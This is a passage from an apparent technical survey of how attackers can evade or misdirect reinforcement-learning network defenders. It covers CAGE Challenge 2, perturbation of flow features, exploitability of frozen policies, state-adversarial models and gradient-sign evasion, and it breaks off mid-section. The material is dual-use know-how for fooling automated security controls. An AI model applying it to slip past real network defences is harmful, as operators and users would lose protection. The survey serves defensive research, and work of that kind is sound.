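# Evasion and Misdirection of Network Defences That Rely on a Single Reinforcement-Learning Policy

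## How a learned network defender works and where an attacker can influence it

An autonomous network defender is a program that monitors a computer network and responds to attacks without waiting for a human operator. It might drop a suspicious connection, inspect a workstation, or wipe a server and rebuild it from a clean copy. Many researchers now build such programs with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns to favour the actions that score well. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2026) reviews 66 significant papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security problems. Fifteen of them concern intrusion detection and seven concern autonomous network defence.

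Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps the program's input to an action or to a probability for each possible action. A single-policy controller makes every decision with one such rule. Its input consists largely of measurements of network activity, and an attacker generates some of that activity. The attacker therefore controls part of the input and can try to choose it so that the policy fails to respond to an intrusion or reacts to the wrong thing.

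### Learning to defend in a simulator

At each step, a defender in charge of a small office network receives an observation, a list of numbers drawn from monitoring data. The list might contain one bit per machine, set to 1 if a sensor has flagged a compromise there. The policy turns the observation into an action, such as restoring a machine, and the step ends with a reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a typical reward scheme: −2 when an attacker compromises a host, −1 when the defender restores one, and +0.1 for a step without intervention. An episode is a run of these steps, and the network resets before the next one begins.

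Early in training, the defender's choices are close to random. The training algorithm then adjusts the neural network's parameters so that actions with better long-run rewards become more likely. The small penalties for intervening matter because a reward that counted only compromises would favour a defender that shut everything down. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a badly chosen reward that leads to a policy of locking every account on the network, which scores well but has no practical value.

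Mistakes on a working network can do serious damage, so researchers train the defender in a simulator. In the usual set-up, as Hicks and colleagues describe it, the "environment" is everything except the defender, including the machines, the ordinary users and the attacker, who follows a fixed script. The policy learns to handle the attackers that the designers wrote. If the developers then freeze the policy, it stops learning and responds to any given observation in the same way for as long as it is in service, so a patient attacker can study its responses.

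The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, written M = (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the network can be in and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ when the defender takes action a in state s. R stands for the rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The defender's aim is a policy π(a | s) that maximises the expected value of

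Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, whereas with γ = 0.001 only the next reward matters in practice.

The model assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is hard to meet in network defence, because an attacker may hold a stolen password or a hidden foothold that no sensor reports. The partially observable version of the model, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ), allows for this. Here Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s and the action is a. The policy must then choose actions based on o, ideally with some memory of earlier observations.

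An attacker can influence the defender through O. The attacker cannot write to the policy, but their actions change the state, which generates the observation. If a clean network and an infiltrated one produce the same observation, a policy without memory must treat them alike, however well it was trained.

The experiments repeatedly use two families of training algorithm, deep Q-networks and actor-critic methods. A deep Q-network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, which is the total future reward to expect from taking that action (Yang, Acuto and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection*). After each step, the algorithm moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate, so a small change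 in the input can switch the action if two estimates are close. Actor-critic methods train one network to output action probabilities and another to estimate the future reward from the current state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common actor-critic method in simulated network defence, limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Three kinds of controller

The simplest controller is a flow-by-flow intrusion detector. A flow is a statistical record of one network connection, including how many packets went each way, how large they were and how long the connection lasted. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a deep Q-network that takes 76 such features and outputs either "benign" or "malicious". The reward depends on whether the output matches the label in the dataset. Training draws the next state at random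 from the same dataset, so the detector's action doesn't affect what comes next, and the discount factor γ is set to 0.001. The detector is therefore effectively a classifier. Attacks on it can borrow directly from research on fooling image classifiers, but their success is weak evidence about a controller whose actions have consequences several steps later.

Controllers that mitigate denial-of-service floods, in which an attacker sends more traffic than the target can handle, do have such consequences. Many of them run in a software-defined network, where a central program installs forwarding rules in the switches. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, give each switch a policy of its own. Its observation has nine parts, among them the traffic rate, the length of the queue, how full the table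 of forwarding rules is, how widely the traffic's sources are spread, and how often the switch has had to ask the central program for instructions. The policy picks one of six actions: allow the traffic, raise an alert, copy the traffic to a monitor, limit its rate, drop it, or quarantine it. The reward combines correct mitigation with penalties for delay, load on the central program and operating cost. (This is not quite a single-policy controller, since there is one policy per switch and a safety filter can overrule each of them.)

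The defender's actions in this design use the same processing capacity as the attack. Dropping or quarantining traffic requires new rules, which the central program must install. The program's next backlog is max(0, d + Σρ − μ), where d is its current backlog, Σρ is the total of requests arriving from all the switches, and μ is the amount of work it can process per step. Packets that match no existing rule generate requests, so an attacker who sends many such packets through one switch can slow the defence at all the others.

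Flood controllers differ in what the policy receives and what it outputs. In *Self-Adaptive Dual-Layer DDoS Mitigation using Autoencoder and Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Al-Shaer and Garlan, 2025), a separate neural network gives each flow a risk score. From these scores, the policy can limit traffic, redirect it, or make the sender solve a puzzle to prove it is genuine. In other systems covered by the survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025), the policy outputs a probability of dropping packets from a given source, and the reward rises with the volume of legitimate traffic that gets through.

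A host-level responder acts on computers instead of connections. It receives alerts and scan results for each computer and chooses which one to inspect, clean or rebuild. Much of the evidence on these responders comes from a single simulated network.

### CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE Challenge 2 is a public competition to build a defender for a simulated company network. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group opened it to entries on 1 April 2022, and the scenario has since become a standard testbed. It runs in a simulator called CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organisers' own account, describe a factory's network of 13 machines in three subnets:

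- a user subnet with five workstations
- an enterprise subnet with three servers and the defender's own machine
- an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends

Firewalls between the subnets force the attacker to take over several machines in turn. The attacker begins each episode with full control of one workstation, and the defender can never evict it from there. To advance, the attacker must find the machines on a subnet, find the services a machine runs, exploit one of those services to gain limited access, and escalate to full ("root") access. On the operational server, it can then repeatedly use an action called Impact, which disrupts the factory's work.

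The defender takes one action per step. Monitor sweeps the whole network for signs of malicious activity, and Analyze examines one machine closely. DeployDecoy sets up a fake service that raises an alert if the attacker tries to exploit it. Remove evicts an attacker who has only limited access. Restore returns a machine to a known good state and works even against root access, but interrupts whoever was using it. Sleep does nothing. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) uses a version in which Monitor runs automatically alongside whatever else the defender does.

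The defender has 145 actions if each target is counted separately: Sleep, Monitor, and eleven choices for each of the 13 machines. It observes 52 bits, four per machine. Two record recent hostile activity (none, a scan or an exploit) and two record the attacker's apparent level of access. MiniCAGE, a faster reimplementation that McFadden and colleagues use, adds each machine's scan history and remaining decoys, which expands the observation to 78 numbers. It also merges the decoy types, which reduces the number of actions to 53.

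The reward consists entirely of penalties, so a perfect score is zero. At every step the defender loses 0.1 for each workstation or operational host under the attacker's full control, except the workstation where the attacker starts, and 1 for each server. It also loses 1 for each Restore, which rebuilds a host, and 10 for each successful Impact. Rebuilding a workstation therefore carries the same penalty as leaving it under the attacker's control for ten steps, while for a server the two penalties are equal after one step. Against the more direct of the two scripted attackers, the top-ranked entry in the competition lost about 14 points per 100-step episode, and one entry built on a single PPO policy lost about 17.

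Those two attackers appear throughout the later research. BLine has prior knowledge of the network and follows a fixed list of machines along the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the layout and takes over every machine it can in one subnet before moving to the next. The organisers ran each entry against both for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), and also against an attacker that does nothing. The network also has simulated users, whose ordinary activity sets off false alarms, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). A defender trained here therefore has some practice at ignoring noise, but not noise designed to mislead it.

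The original simulator also has faults. *CybORG++* (2024), which introduced a corrected version, lists cases where exploits do not appear in the defender's observation and where only some kinds of exploit trigger the penalty. An attack that succeeds in the uncorrected simulator may succeed partly because of such a fault.

### One malicious connection, from packets to action

Suppose malware on an office workstation contacts a server outside the company. A sensor records the packets, and software groups them into a flow and computes the flow's features. The policy receives these features, and its output determines whether the defence acts on the connection.

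Suppose the workstation sends 20 packets totalling 4,000 bytes in an exchange that lasts two seconds. The features will include an outgoing rate of 10 packets per second and an average outgoing packet size of 200 bytes. If the malware pads its packets until they total 8,000 bytes, the average size rises to 400 bytes and the number of bytes per second also rises, while the packet rate stays the same. The attacker chooses the total size, but the averages and rates follow by arithmetic, so padding cannot set them independently.

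Zhang and colleagues build this distinction into their attack on the flow detector. They let the attacker change five features freely within the range found in the data: the packet count and total bytes in each direction, and the duration. They recalculate eight more features from those five and keep the other 63 fixed.

That is more realistic than letting an attacker rewrite all 76 numbers, as several earlier studies did, but it still assumes too much control over the packets coming back. An attacker controls those packets only by also running the machine at the far end, as when malware reports to its owner. Someone probing a company's web server can influence the replies only by changing the requests. The rules are also inconsistent, because the features held fixed in this dataset include statistics that real padding or delay could easily change, such as the largest packet size and the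 variation in the gaps between packets. A set of altered features can satisfy all of these rules and still describe a connection that nobody could produce.

| The attacker's reach | Examples | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Number, size and timing of the packets it sends; extra connections; choice of which machine to attack | The attack still has to work |
| Indirect | Averages and rates; replies from other machines; queue lengths; alerts | Arithmetic, other people's machines, and the sensors' error rates |
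| None, through traffic alone | The parameters of a frozen policy; the software that computes features; the records of past connections | Needs a separate break-in, or access during training |

The attacker has coarser influence over a host-level responder. If the same malware tries to exploit a neighbouring machine in MiniCAGE, the two activity bits for that machine should change from 0,0 to 1,1, with a 5 percent chance that the exploit goes unrecorded. The attacker can influence those bits only through its choice of action, target and timing, and each choice has some probability of being recorded. A flood controller's relevant measurements are mostly totals over many senders, so the attacker's influence grows with its share of the traffic.

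### Evasion and misdirection

*Safeguard* (2026), which tests automated security policies in a software-defined network, anticipates attacks that try to "circumvent, or even mislead" those policies. Circumventing a policy, or evasion, means shaping malicious activity so that the policy takes no effective action against it. Many papers use "evasion" more loosely, for any attack on a model that has finished training. Misleading a policy, or misdirection, means producing traffic that makes it act against the wrong target or harm legitimate users.

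Potteiger and colleagues added one tool of each kind to CAGE Challenge 2. The evasion tool is a stealthy exploit, which Monitor detects 10 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary exploit. If detections are independent, an attacker who needs three exploits to reach the operational server has about a 1 in 8,000 chance that Monitor misses all three with the ordinary exploit, and a 73 percent chance with the stealthy one. A decoy may still catch the intruder, or the defender may find it by running Analyze on a machine that has raised no alarm. But if such machines were nearly always safe during training, the policy had little incentive to learn to run that check. Part of this weakness comes from the sensor rather than the learning, since a defender following hand-written rules would not receive those alerts either.

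For misdirection, the attacker has an added denial-of-service action that floods the services on a chosen machine. It can flood an unimportant workstation while advancing elsewhere, but it cannot make progress on a machine while flooding it. When the diversion works, it does so because the defender has only one action per step. Using Restore on the flooded workstation loses the defender a point, interrupts a user, and uses up the turn in which it could have cleaned a server.

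An attacker can also use misdirection to make the defence harm its own users. A flood controller's quarantine action cuts devices off, so an attacker who got the policy to quarantine legitimate devices would deny them service while sending little traffic. Such an attacker might exploit the fact, noted by Jamshidi and colleagues, that a synchronised burst of harmless activity, such as many devices fetching a firmware update at once, can resemble a distributed attack. Their policy has to weigh several measurements together to tell the two apart.

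### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, classifies attacks by when they happen in the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For learned network defenders, three of these factors most affect how much a result means.

One difference is how much the attacker knows about the policy. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, and so can calculate which way to move each input to push the output towards "benign". Zhang and colleagues assume this, as does their follow-up study, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A black-box attacker can only watch the policy's outputs or their effects. Some experiments let this attacker read the exact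 score behind each decision, whereas someone outside a real network may learn only that a connection stopped working. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know the neural network's design or have some of its training data. White-box results are much better evidence of how fragile a policy is than of how likely an attack is, because outsiders do not normally have access to a defender's parameters. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of what a real attacker could know and do to assess several published attacks, with the aim of directing defenders to the threats that matter.

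An attacker can target a policy while it is learning or after training. Poisoning corrupts the data or rewards from which the policy learns, and so changes the policy itself. An attack after training manipulates the policy's observations and leaves the policy unchanged. Freezing a policy prevents further poisoning but also makes its responses permanent. Systems that keep adapting remain open to poisoning. In the design by Duan and colleagues, for example, the results of puzzles sent to suspicious senders, some of whom are attackers, feed back into the network that assigns the risk scores.

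Finally, an experiment may alter the numbers fed to the policy or send real traffic. In experiments on numbers, researchers take a recorded feature vector x, add a change δ, and check whether the policy gives the wrong answer for x + δ. They cap the change with a perturbation budget, usually written ε. Under the most common rule, no feature may change by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues scale each feature by its range in the data and examine budgets of up to 0.04, or 4 percent of that range. A few enormous flows can set the top of the range, and 4 percent of it may then exceed a feature's entire value in an ordinary connection. The budget was a natural measure for images, where it limits what a viewer would notice, but nobody looks at flow records that way. In practice, the attacker is limited to changes that leave a connection that can exist and still serve the attacker's purpose.

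Sending traffic settles that question because the features come from packets that crossed a network, but it is much harder to do. Cylab's *Adv-Bot*, a study of botnet traffic, observes that most researchers fool a model with altered features and leave out the reverse step of turning those features back into a working attack.

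## Theory: when a fixed policy can be exploited

An attacker who knows how a defence responds can usually do more damage than one who doesn't, and the difference can be measured using game theory. The defender chooses a policy π, the attacker chooses a strategy σ, and L(π, σ) is the defender's expected loss over an episode. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains what the defender loses.

Few real intruders aim only to maximise the defender's loss, as a zero-sum attacker does. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, model an attacker who loses some reward with each attempt on a server and may want either to control servers or to knock them offline. The zero-sum attacker is still useful as a worst case, because an intruder with the same options but other aims cannot cause the defender a greater loss.

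### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response to π is an attacker strategy that does the most damage to that particular policy:

BR(π) = arg max_σ L(π, σ)

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies (π\*, σ\*) from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a zero-sum game this means that, for every π and every σ,

L(π\*, σ) ≤ L(π\*, σ\*) ≤ L(π, σ\*)

The quantity in the middle is the value of the game, v. A defender who plays π\* loses at most v on average whatever the attacker does, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Exploitability is the gap between a policy's worst case and that guarantee:

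E(π) = max_σ L(π, σ) − v

Published figures for "exploitability" do not all measure this gap. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for solving large games, defines exploitability as the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response, so it counts the attacker's mistakes as well as the defender's. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses the best responder's reward without subtracting the game's value. Omitting the subtraction makes no difference when that value is zero, but it matters in CAGE Challenge 2, where the defender can only lose points.

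### A defender with two paths to watch

Suppose an attacker can reach a company's servers by path A or path B, and the defender can inspect only one of them. The defender's losses are:

| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender inspects A | 0 | 4 |
| Defender inspects B | 10 | 0 |

A developer trains a policy against a scripted attacker who always uses B. The policy learns to inspect B every time and scores a perfect 0. An attacker's best response to this policy is to use A, and the defender then loses 10. A policy that always inspects A does better in the worst case, where it loses only 4.

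Randomising does better still. Let p be the probability of inspecting A. An attack on A then has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), and an attack on B has an expected cost of 4p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where they meet:

10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 5/7 and the expected loss is 20/7 ≈ 2.86

The attacker can guarantee the same average loss by using A with probability 2/7. The defender then loses an average of 4 × 5/7 = 20/7 by inspecting A and 10 × 2/7 = 20/7 by inspecting B. The value of the game is therefore 20/7, or about 2.86. "Always inspect B" has an exploitability of 10 − 2.86 = 7.14, and "always inspect A" has an exploitability of 4 − 2.86 = 1.14.

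The equilibrium policy loses 2.86 per episode against the scripted attacker. A competition scored against that attacker alone would rank it below "always inspect B", the most exploitable policy available. CAGE Challenge 2 ranked its entries against scripted attackers, so its scores are poor evidence of how those entries would do against an attacker who had studied them.

The example also shows how an experiment can overstate a policy's faults. When the best-responding attacker replaces the scripted one, the loss of "always inspect B" rises from 0 to 10. But any defender would lose at least 2.86 to a good enough attacker, so a better policy could have avoided at most 7.14 of that loss. In a simulator the size of CAGE Challenge 2, calculating v exactly is impractical, so an experimenter can measure the rise without knowing how much of it was avoidable.

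### How freezing a policy helps the attacker

When the attacker and defender are both learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. Eghtesad and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees that learning will converge then no longer hold. The attacker doesn't have this problem if the defender's policy is fixed.

Suppose the next state depends on the defender's action a and the attacker's action b, with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Once π is fixed, the attacker can average over everything the defender might observe and do:

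P_π(s′ | s, b) = Σₒ O(o | s) Σₐ π(a | o) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The defender's choices are now part of the transition probabilities, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which it picks b and receives the defender's loss as a reward. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a paper about an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, uses the same reduction. When every other player is fixed, any single-agent reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for a best response.

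If the defender's policy has memory, the state s must include the memory's contents. An attacker who sees only part of the network faces a partially observable problem, which is harder but still has only one decision-maker.

Finding an exploit can be easier than training the defender. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an AI player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training deep Q-networks against frozen copies of it. A small network is enough because the opponent no longer changes. The attacker also does not need to randomise, since a finite Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

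A frozen policy is not always badly exploitable, however. The Liar's Poker attackers won only about 0.25 units per round against later versions of the player. In the two-path game, a frozen policy that inspects A with probability 5/7 has an exploitability of zero. An attacker who read its parameters would gain nothing, provided the random draws stay secret until the attacker has committed to a path. If the attacker can see which path the defender is inspecting before choosing, randomising no longer helps and the defender's best achievable worst case goes back to 4.

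A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. If it causes a loss of 10, the worst case is at least that bad, but an attacker that finds no weakness may just have searched badly. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an equilibrium that nobody has refuted with the available computing power as "resource-bounded".

The reduction also leaves out the difficulty of learning an attack. Training by trial and error can take thousands of episodes, and on a live network each one is an attempted break-in that might alert the staff. The attacker also isn't told what reward each attempt earned. An attacker with a copy of the policy and a good simulator avoids both problems, so the practical danger depends heavily on whether outsiders can get that copy or build a close substitute.

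### Is having one policy the fault?

In the two-path example, a defender can achieve the equilibrium with a single policy that inspects A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. Choosing between the policies "always inspect A" and "always inspect B" with the same probabilities is equivalent, although neither policy achieves the equilibrium alone.

Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn proved in 1953, extends this to games with many steps. A player can randomise once, by drawing a complete plan before the game starts and following it throughout (a mixed strategy), or separately at each decision (a behaviour strategy). According to the theorem, as stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall, meaning that players remember what they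 knew and what they chose at all their earlier moves. Two strategies are equivalent if each point in the game has the same probability of being reached under both.

For a mixture that draws policy i with probability wᵢ, the matching single policy is

π(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h) / Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(h)

Here h is the history of what the defender has observed and done, and ρᵢ(h) is the probability that policy i would have taken the defender's past actions in h, given the observations. At each step, the single policy averages the action probabilities of the policies in the mixture, weighting each by the probability that the defender has been following it, given h. Since the single policy and the mixture produce the same events with the same probabilities, even an attacker who adapts during the episode does equally well against either.

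A policy without memory cannot always match a mixture of policies. Suppose an inspection now takes two steps and catches the intruder only if the defender stays on the same path for both. A mixture that chooses path A for both steps with probability 5/7 and path B for both with probability 2/7 still loses 2.86. A single policy with memory can match it by inspecting A with probability 5/7 at the first step and repeating its choice at the second.

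A memoryless policy that receives the same quiet observation at both steps must choose A with the same probability p each time. It completes an inspection of A with probability p² and of B with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise, it switches between them and completes neither. The expected loss is 10(1 − p²) from an attack on A and 4(1 − (1 − p)²) from an attack on B, and the two are equal when p ≈ 0.786.

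| Two-step defender | Loss if attacker uses A | Loss if attacker uses B | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture, or one randomising policy with memory | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Best memoryless randomising policy | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Always inspect A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always inspect B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A set of memoryless policies can have an advantage over any one of them, because drawing one at the start of the episode acts as a form of memory. Developers can also put some memory into the observation. Eghtesad and colleagues add two fields to their defender's observation to hold such memory, and MiniCAGE's record of past scans serves a similar purpose.

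Whether a defender can learn to randomise also depends on the training algorithm. A deep Q-network takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it cannot randomise once exploration is switched off. PPO outputs action probabilities and could represent the 5/7 policy, but training against a fixed script does not reward randomising. If the attacker always uses B, every inspection of A loses 4, so training will push the probability of inspecting A towards zero.

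Having one policy is therefore not a fault in itself. Many single-policy controllers are exploitable because they are deterministic, lack memory or were trained against too few opponents. Adding policies helps only if they correct one of these faults. For example, a mixture of a hundred policies that all learned to inspect B would still lose 10. The double-oracle algorithm can find useful additions by repeatedly adding a best response to each side's set of strategies.

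### Predictability, narrow training and sensitivity

In the two-path game, narrow training and predictability each add a measurable amount to the worst-case loss. "Always inspect B" can lose 10 points. Training against attackers on both paths, while still requiring a fixed choice, would have led to "always inspect A", which has a worst-case loss of 4. Narrow training therefore accounts for 6 of the 10 points. Randomising would save a further 1.14, which is the loss due to predictability. The remaining 2.86 is the value of the game.

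The two weaknesses need different remedies. Secret randomness makes a defender harder to predict, but doesn't help one that has never learned how to respond on path A. Training against a wider range of opponents addresses that gap, though the resulting policy may still make the same choice every time. Eghtesad and colleagues identify overfitting to the opponent's policy as one of the main weaknesses of training a defender as if its opponent were part of the environment.

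Even an equilibrium policy protects only against the moves in the model. If the real network has a third path, C, that the designers overlooked, the guarantee of 2.86 does not cover it. Foo and Schipper study games in which a player is unaware of some possible moves, and show that a version of Kuhn's theorem still holds under perfect recall and a further condition that rules out false beliefs about past events. But players can randomise only over plans they can conceive of, so a defender trained without path C cannot draw a plan that covers it.

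Sensitivity to small input changes is a separate cause. A controller that reads 76 flow features might switch from "block" to "allow" when one feature changes slightly, even if it was trained against a wide range of attacks. The two-path defender cannot have this weakness because it receives no input before choosing.

### A model of attacks on the observation

The standard model of sensitivity is the state-adversarial Markov decision process from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked the flow detector. The process is written (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where p gives the transition probabilities and B(s) is the set of states the attacker may present when the true state is s. The attacker is a function ν that replaces s with ν(s) in B(s). The defender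 acts on ν(s), but the network still evolves from s.

For a fixed policy, the value under the most damaging attacker satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

This is the usual equation for an optimal policy, except that the attacker minimises where a decision-maker would normally maximise. The attacker's action is to choose the false state ŝ. Because the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker again faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

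Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has three states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other earns it in the second and third. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy has a value of 100 from every state. An attacker who can present any state as any other can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores its input. Such a policy would be of little use in a real network, where a defender has to respond to alerts.

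An attacker can exploit a defender even if the defender accurately estimates how good each action is. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) explain in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that the estimate may be perfect for the state the defender thinks it is in, but the attacker picks a false state whose best action is a bad one in the true state.

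Some of this weakness comes from neural networks and some from the policy itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests an agent that has to cross a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The agent's policy is stored in a table rather than a neural network, but an attacker who shifts its observed position by one square can still make it hit a trap repeatedly. A policy that uses its history almost eliminates the effect, even with a memory of only eight internal states.

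Memory makes a robust policy possible but does not guarantee one. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues train PPO to control a simulated four-legged robot. Random noise within the perturbation budget lowers its average reward from 5,687 to 5,261, whereas a trained attacker with the same budget lowers it to −872. A version with memory but no robust training still falls to −513 under attack. Because random noise does much less damage than a trained attacker, a defender's tolerance of ordinary false alarms is weak evidence that it can withstand a deliberate attack.

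### The bound on lost value

Zhang and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that the damage is limited if the policy's action probabilities change little within B(s). Their measure of change is the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Their bound is

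max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ c × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where V is the policy's value without an attacker and

c = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|

The constant needs a small correction. The proof relies on a theorem from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which limits how far the returns of two policies can differ. That theorem has two terms, and the first is divided by 1 − γ. The 2020 proof omits the division. With it restored, the constant becomes

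c = 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²

A simple case shows that the printed bound can fail. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step until its first mistake, then loses 1 on that step and every step after. If γ = 0.5 and the attacker raises the chance of a mistake from 0 to 1 percent per step, the policy's value falls by about 0.079. The printed bound allows a fall of at most 0.06, while the corrected one allows 0.08. At γ = 0.99 the correction is only about 1 percent, from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward, and the qualitative conclusion is unchanged.

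A more serious limitation is that the bound is loose for controllers that plan ahead. At γ = 0.99, no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound improves on this limit only if D_TV is below 0.01, which means the attacker cannot shift even 1 percent of the action probability in any state. For a deep Q-network, D_TV is either 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees no loss if no allowed change alters any action, and otherwise guarantees nothing useful. For the flow detector, with γ = 0.001, c is only about twice the largest reward.

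The bound is more useful as a guide to training, because it gives a reason to penalise a policy whose action probabilities change sharply between neighbouring inputs. The same paper proposes robust training based on this penalty.

### What the model assumes about the attacker

The attacker in this model knows the true state, can alter the observation at every step, and in the worst case chooses the most damaging alteration each time. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker follows a fixed, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state. These restrictions do not weaken the attacker when the defender's policy is fixed and memoryless, because a rule of this kind is then optimal. An attacker might gain by varying the deception over time against a defender with memory, but the analysis does not cover that case.

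The attacker is also confined to B(s), which the experiments define as every input within ε of the true one. For network traffic, this set includes impossible connections, so the calculated worst case may be too pessimistic. But the set also leaves out large changes that an attacker could easily make, such as sending ten times as many packets, and to that extent the result is too optimistic.

The state-adversarial model's most important assumption is that the attacker changes what the defender observes, not the network itself. This fits an attacker who tampers with the feed between a sensor and the policy. But an attacker who pads a connection or floods a workstation changes the network's true state, and the defender observes that change correctly. The two-player game, in which both sides act on the network, models such attacks better, but the bound does not apply to it. The state-adversarial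 model is still a fair approximation when the altered traffic affects little beyond the measured features.

### Blind spots

Under partial observability, an attacker can exploit the policy without any false input, for example when a compromised machine produces the same observation as a clean one. The bound above does not measure this weakness. With no false input, B(s) = {s}, and the bound correctly gives a loss of zero because it compares the policy's performance under attack with its ordinary performance, which already reflects the blind spot.

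A defender with memory can do better by keeping a belief, a probability for each possible true state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such a defender revises its belief after each action and observation. In the notation used here, the revision is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The result is only as good as the assumptions about the attacker built into P and O. Potteiger and colleagues' version of CAGE Challenge 2 includes an ordinary exploit, which is detected 95 percent of the time, and a stealthy one, which is detected 10 percent of the time. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker has just exploited a certain machine, and that false alarms never happen. If no alert appears, the chance of a compromise falls to 1.2 percent for the ordinary exploit, but only to 18.4 percent for the stealthy one.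 A defender that has encountered only the ordinary exploit will act as if the chance is 1.2 percent when it is actually 18.4 percent, even though every sensor reading is genuine.

A defender can have blind spots even when its sensors detect every probe. In the game that Eghtesad and colleagues study, the attacker takes over servers by probing them, and each probe makes the next more likely to succeed. In the baseline version, the defender sees every probe but not whether it worked. With the paper's parameters, five probes give the attacker about a 53 percent chance of controlling the server, and the defender observes the same thing whether or not the attacker has control. The defender can rebuild the server, which takes it offline for seven steps, or leave it running and risk that the attacker controls it.

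Better training can teach a defender to make that choice well, or to check quiet machines occasionally, but the defender needs a better sensor to get the missing information. In the original two-path game, a sensor that revealed the attacker's path in half of all episodes, whichever path it was, would reduce the value of the game from 2.86 to 1.43.

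## Experiments that alter recorded traffic to fool RL intrusion detectors

The easiest way to test whether an attacker could evade a learned detector is to take records of malicious connections, change some of the numbers, and count how many the detector then labels benign. The detectors in these experiments judge one flow at a time, so the results provide evidence about sensitivity to small input changes but almost none about predictability. The experiments also test only evasion, not attempts to make harmless traffic look malicious.

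### Following the gradient

Someone who knows a neural network's parameters can calculate, for every input feature, whether a small increase would push the output towards "benign" or away from it. That list of slopes is the gradient. Let J(θ, x, benign) be a loss that is small when a network with parameters θ is confident that flow x is benign. The attacker looks for a change δ that lowers J while moving no feature by more than the budget ε. For small changes,

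J(θ, x + δ, benign) ≈ J(θ, x, benign) + ∇ₓJ · δ

and the best choice under that cap moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers J:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, benign))

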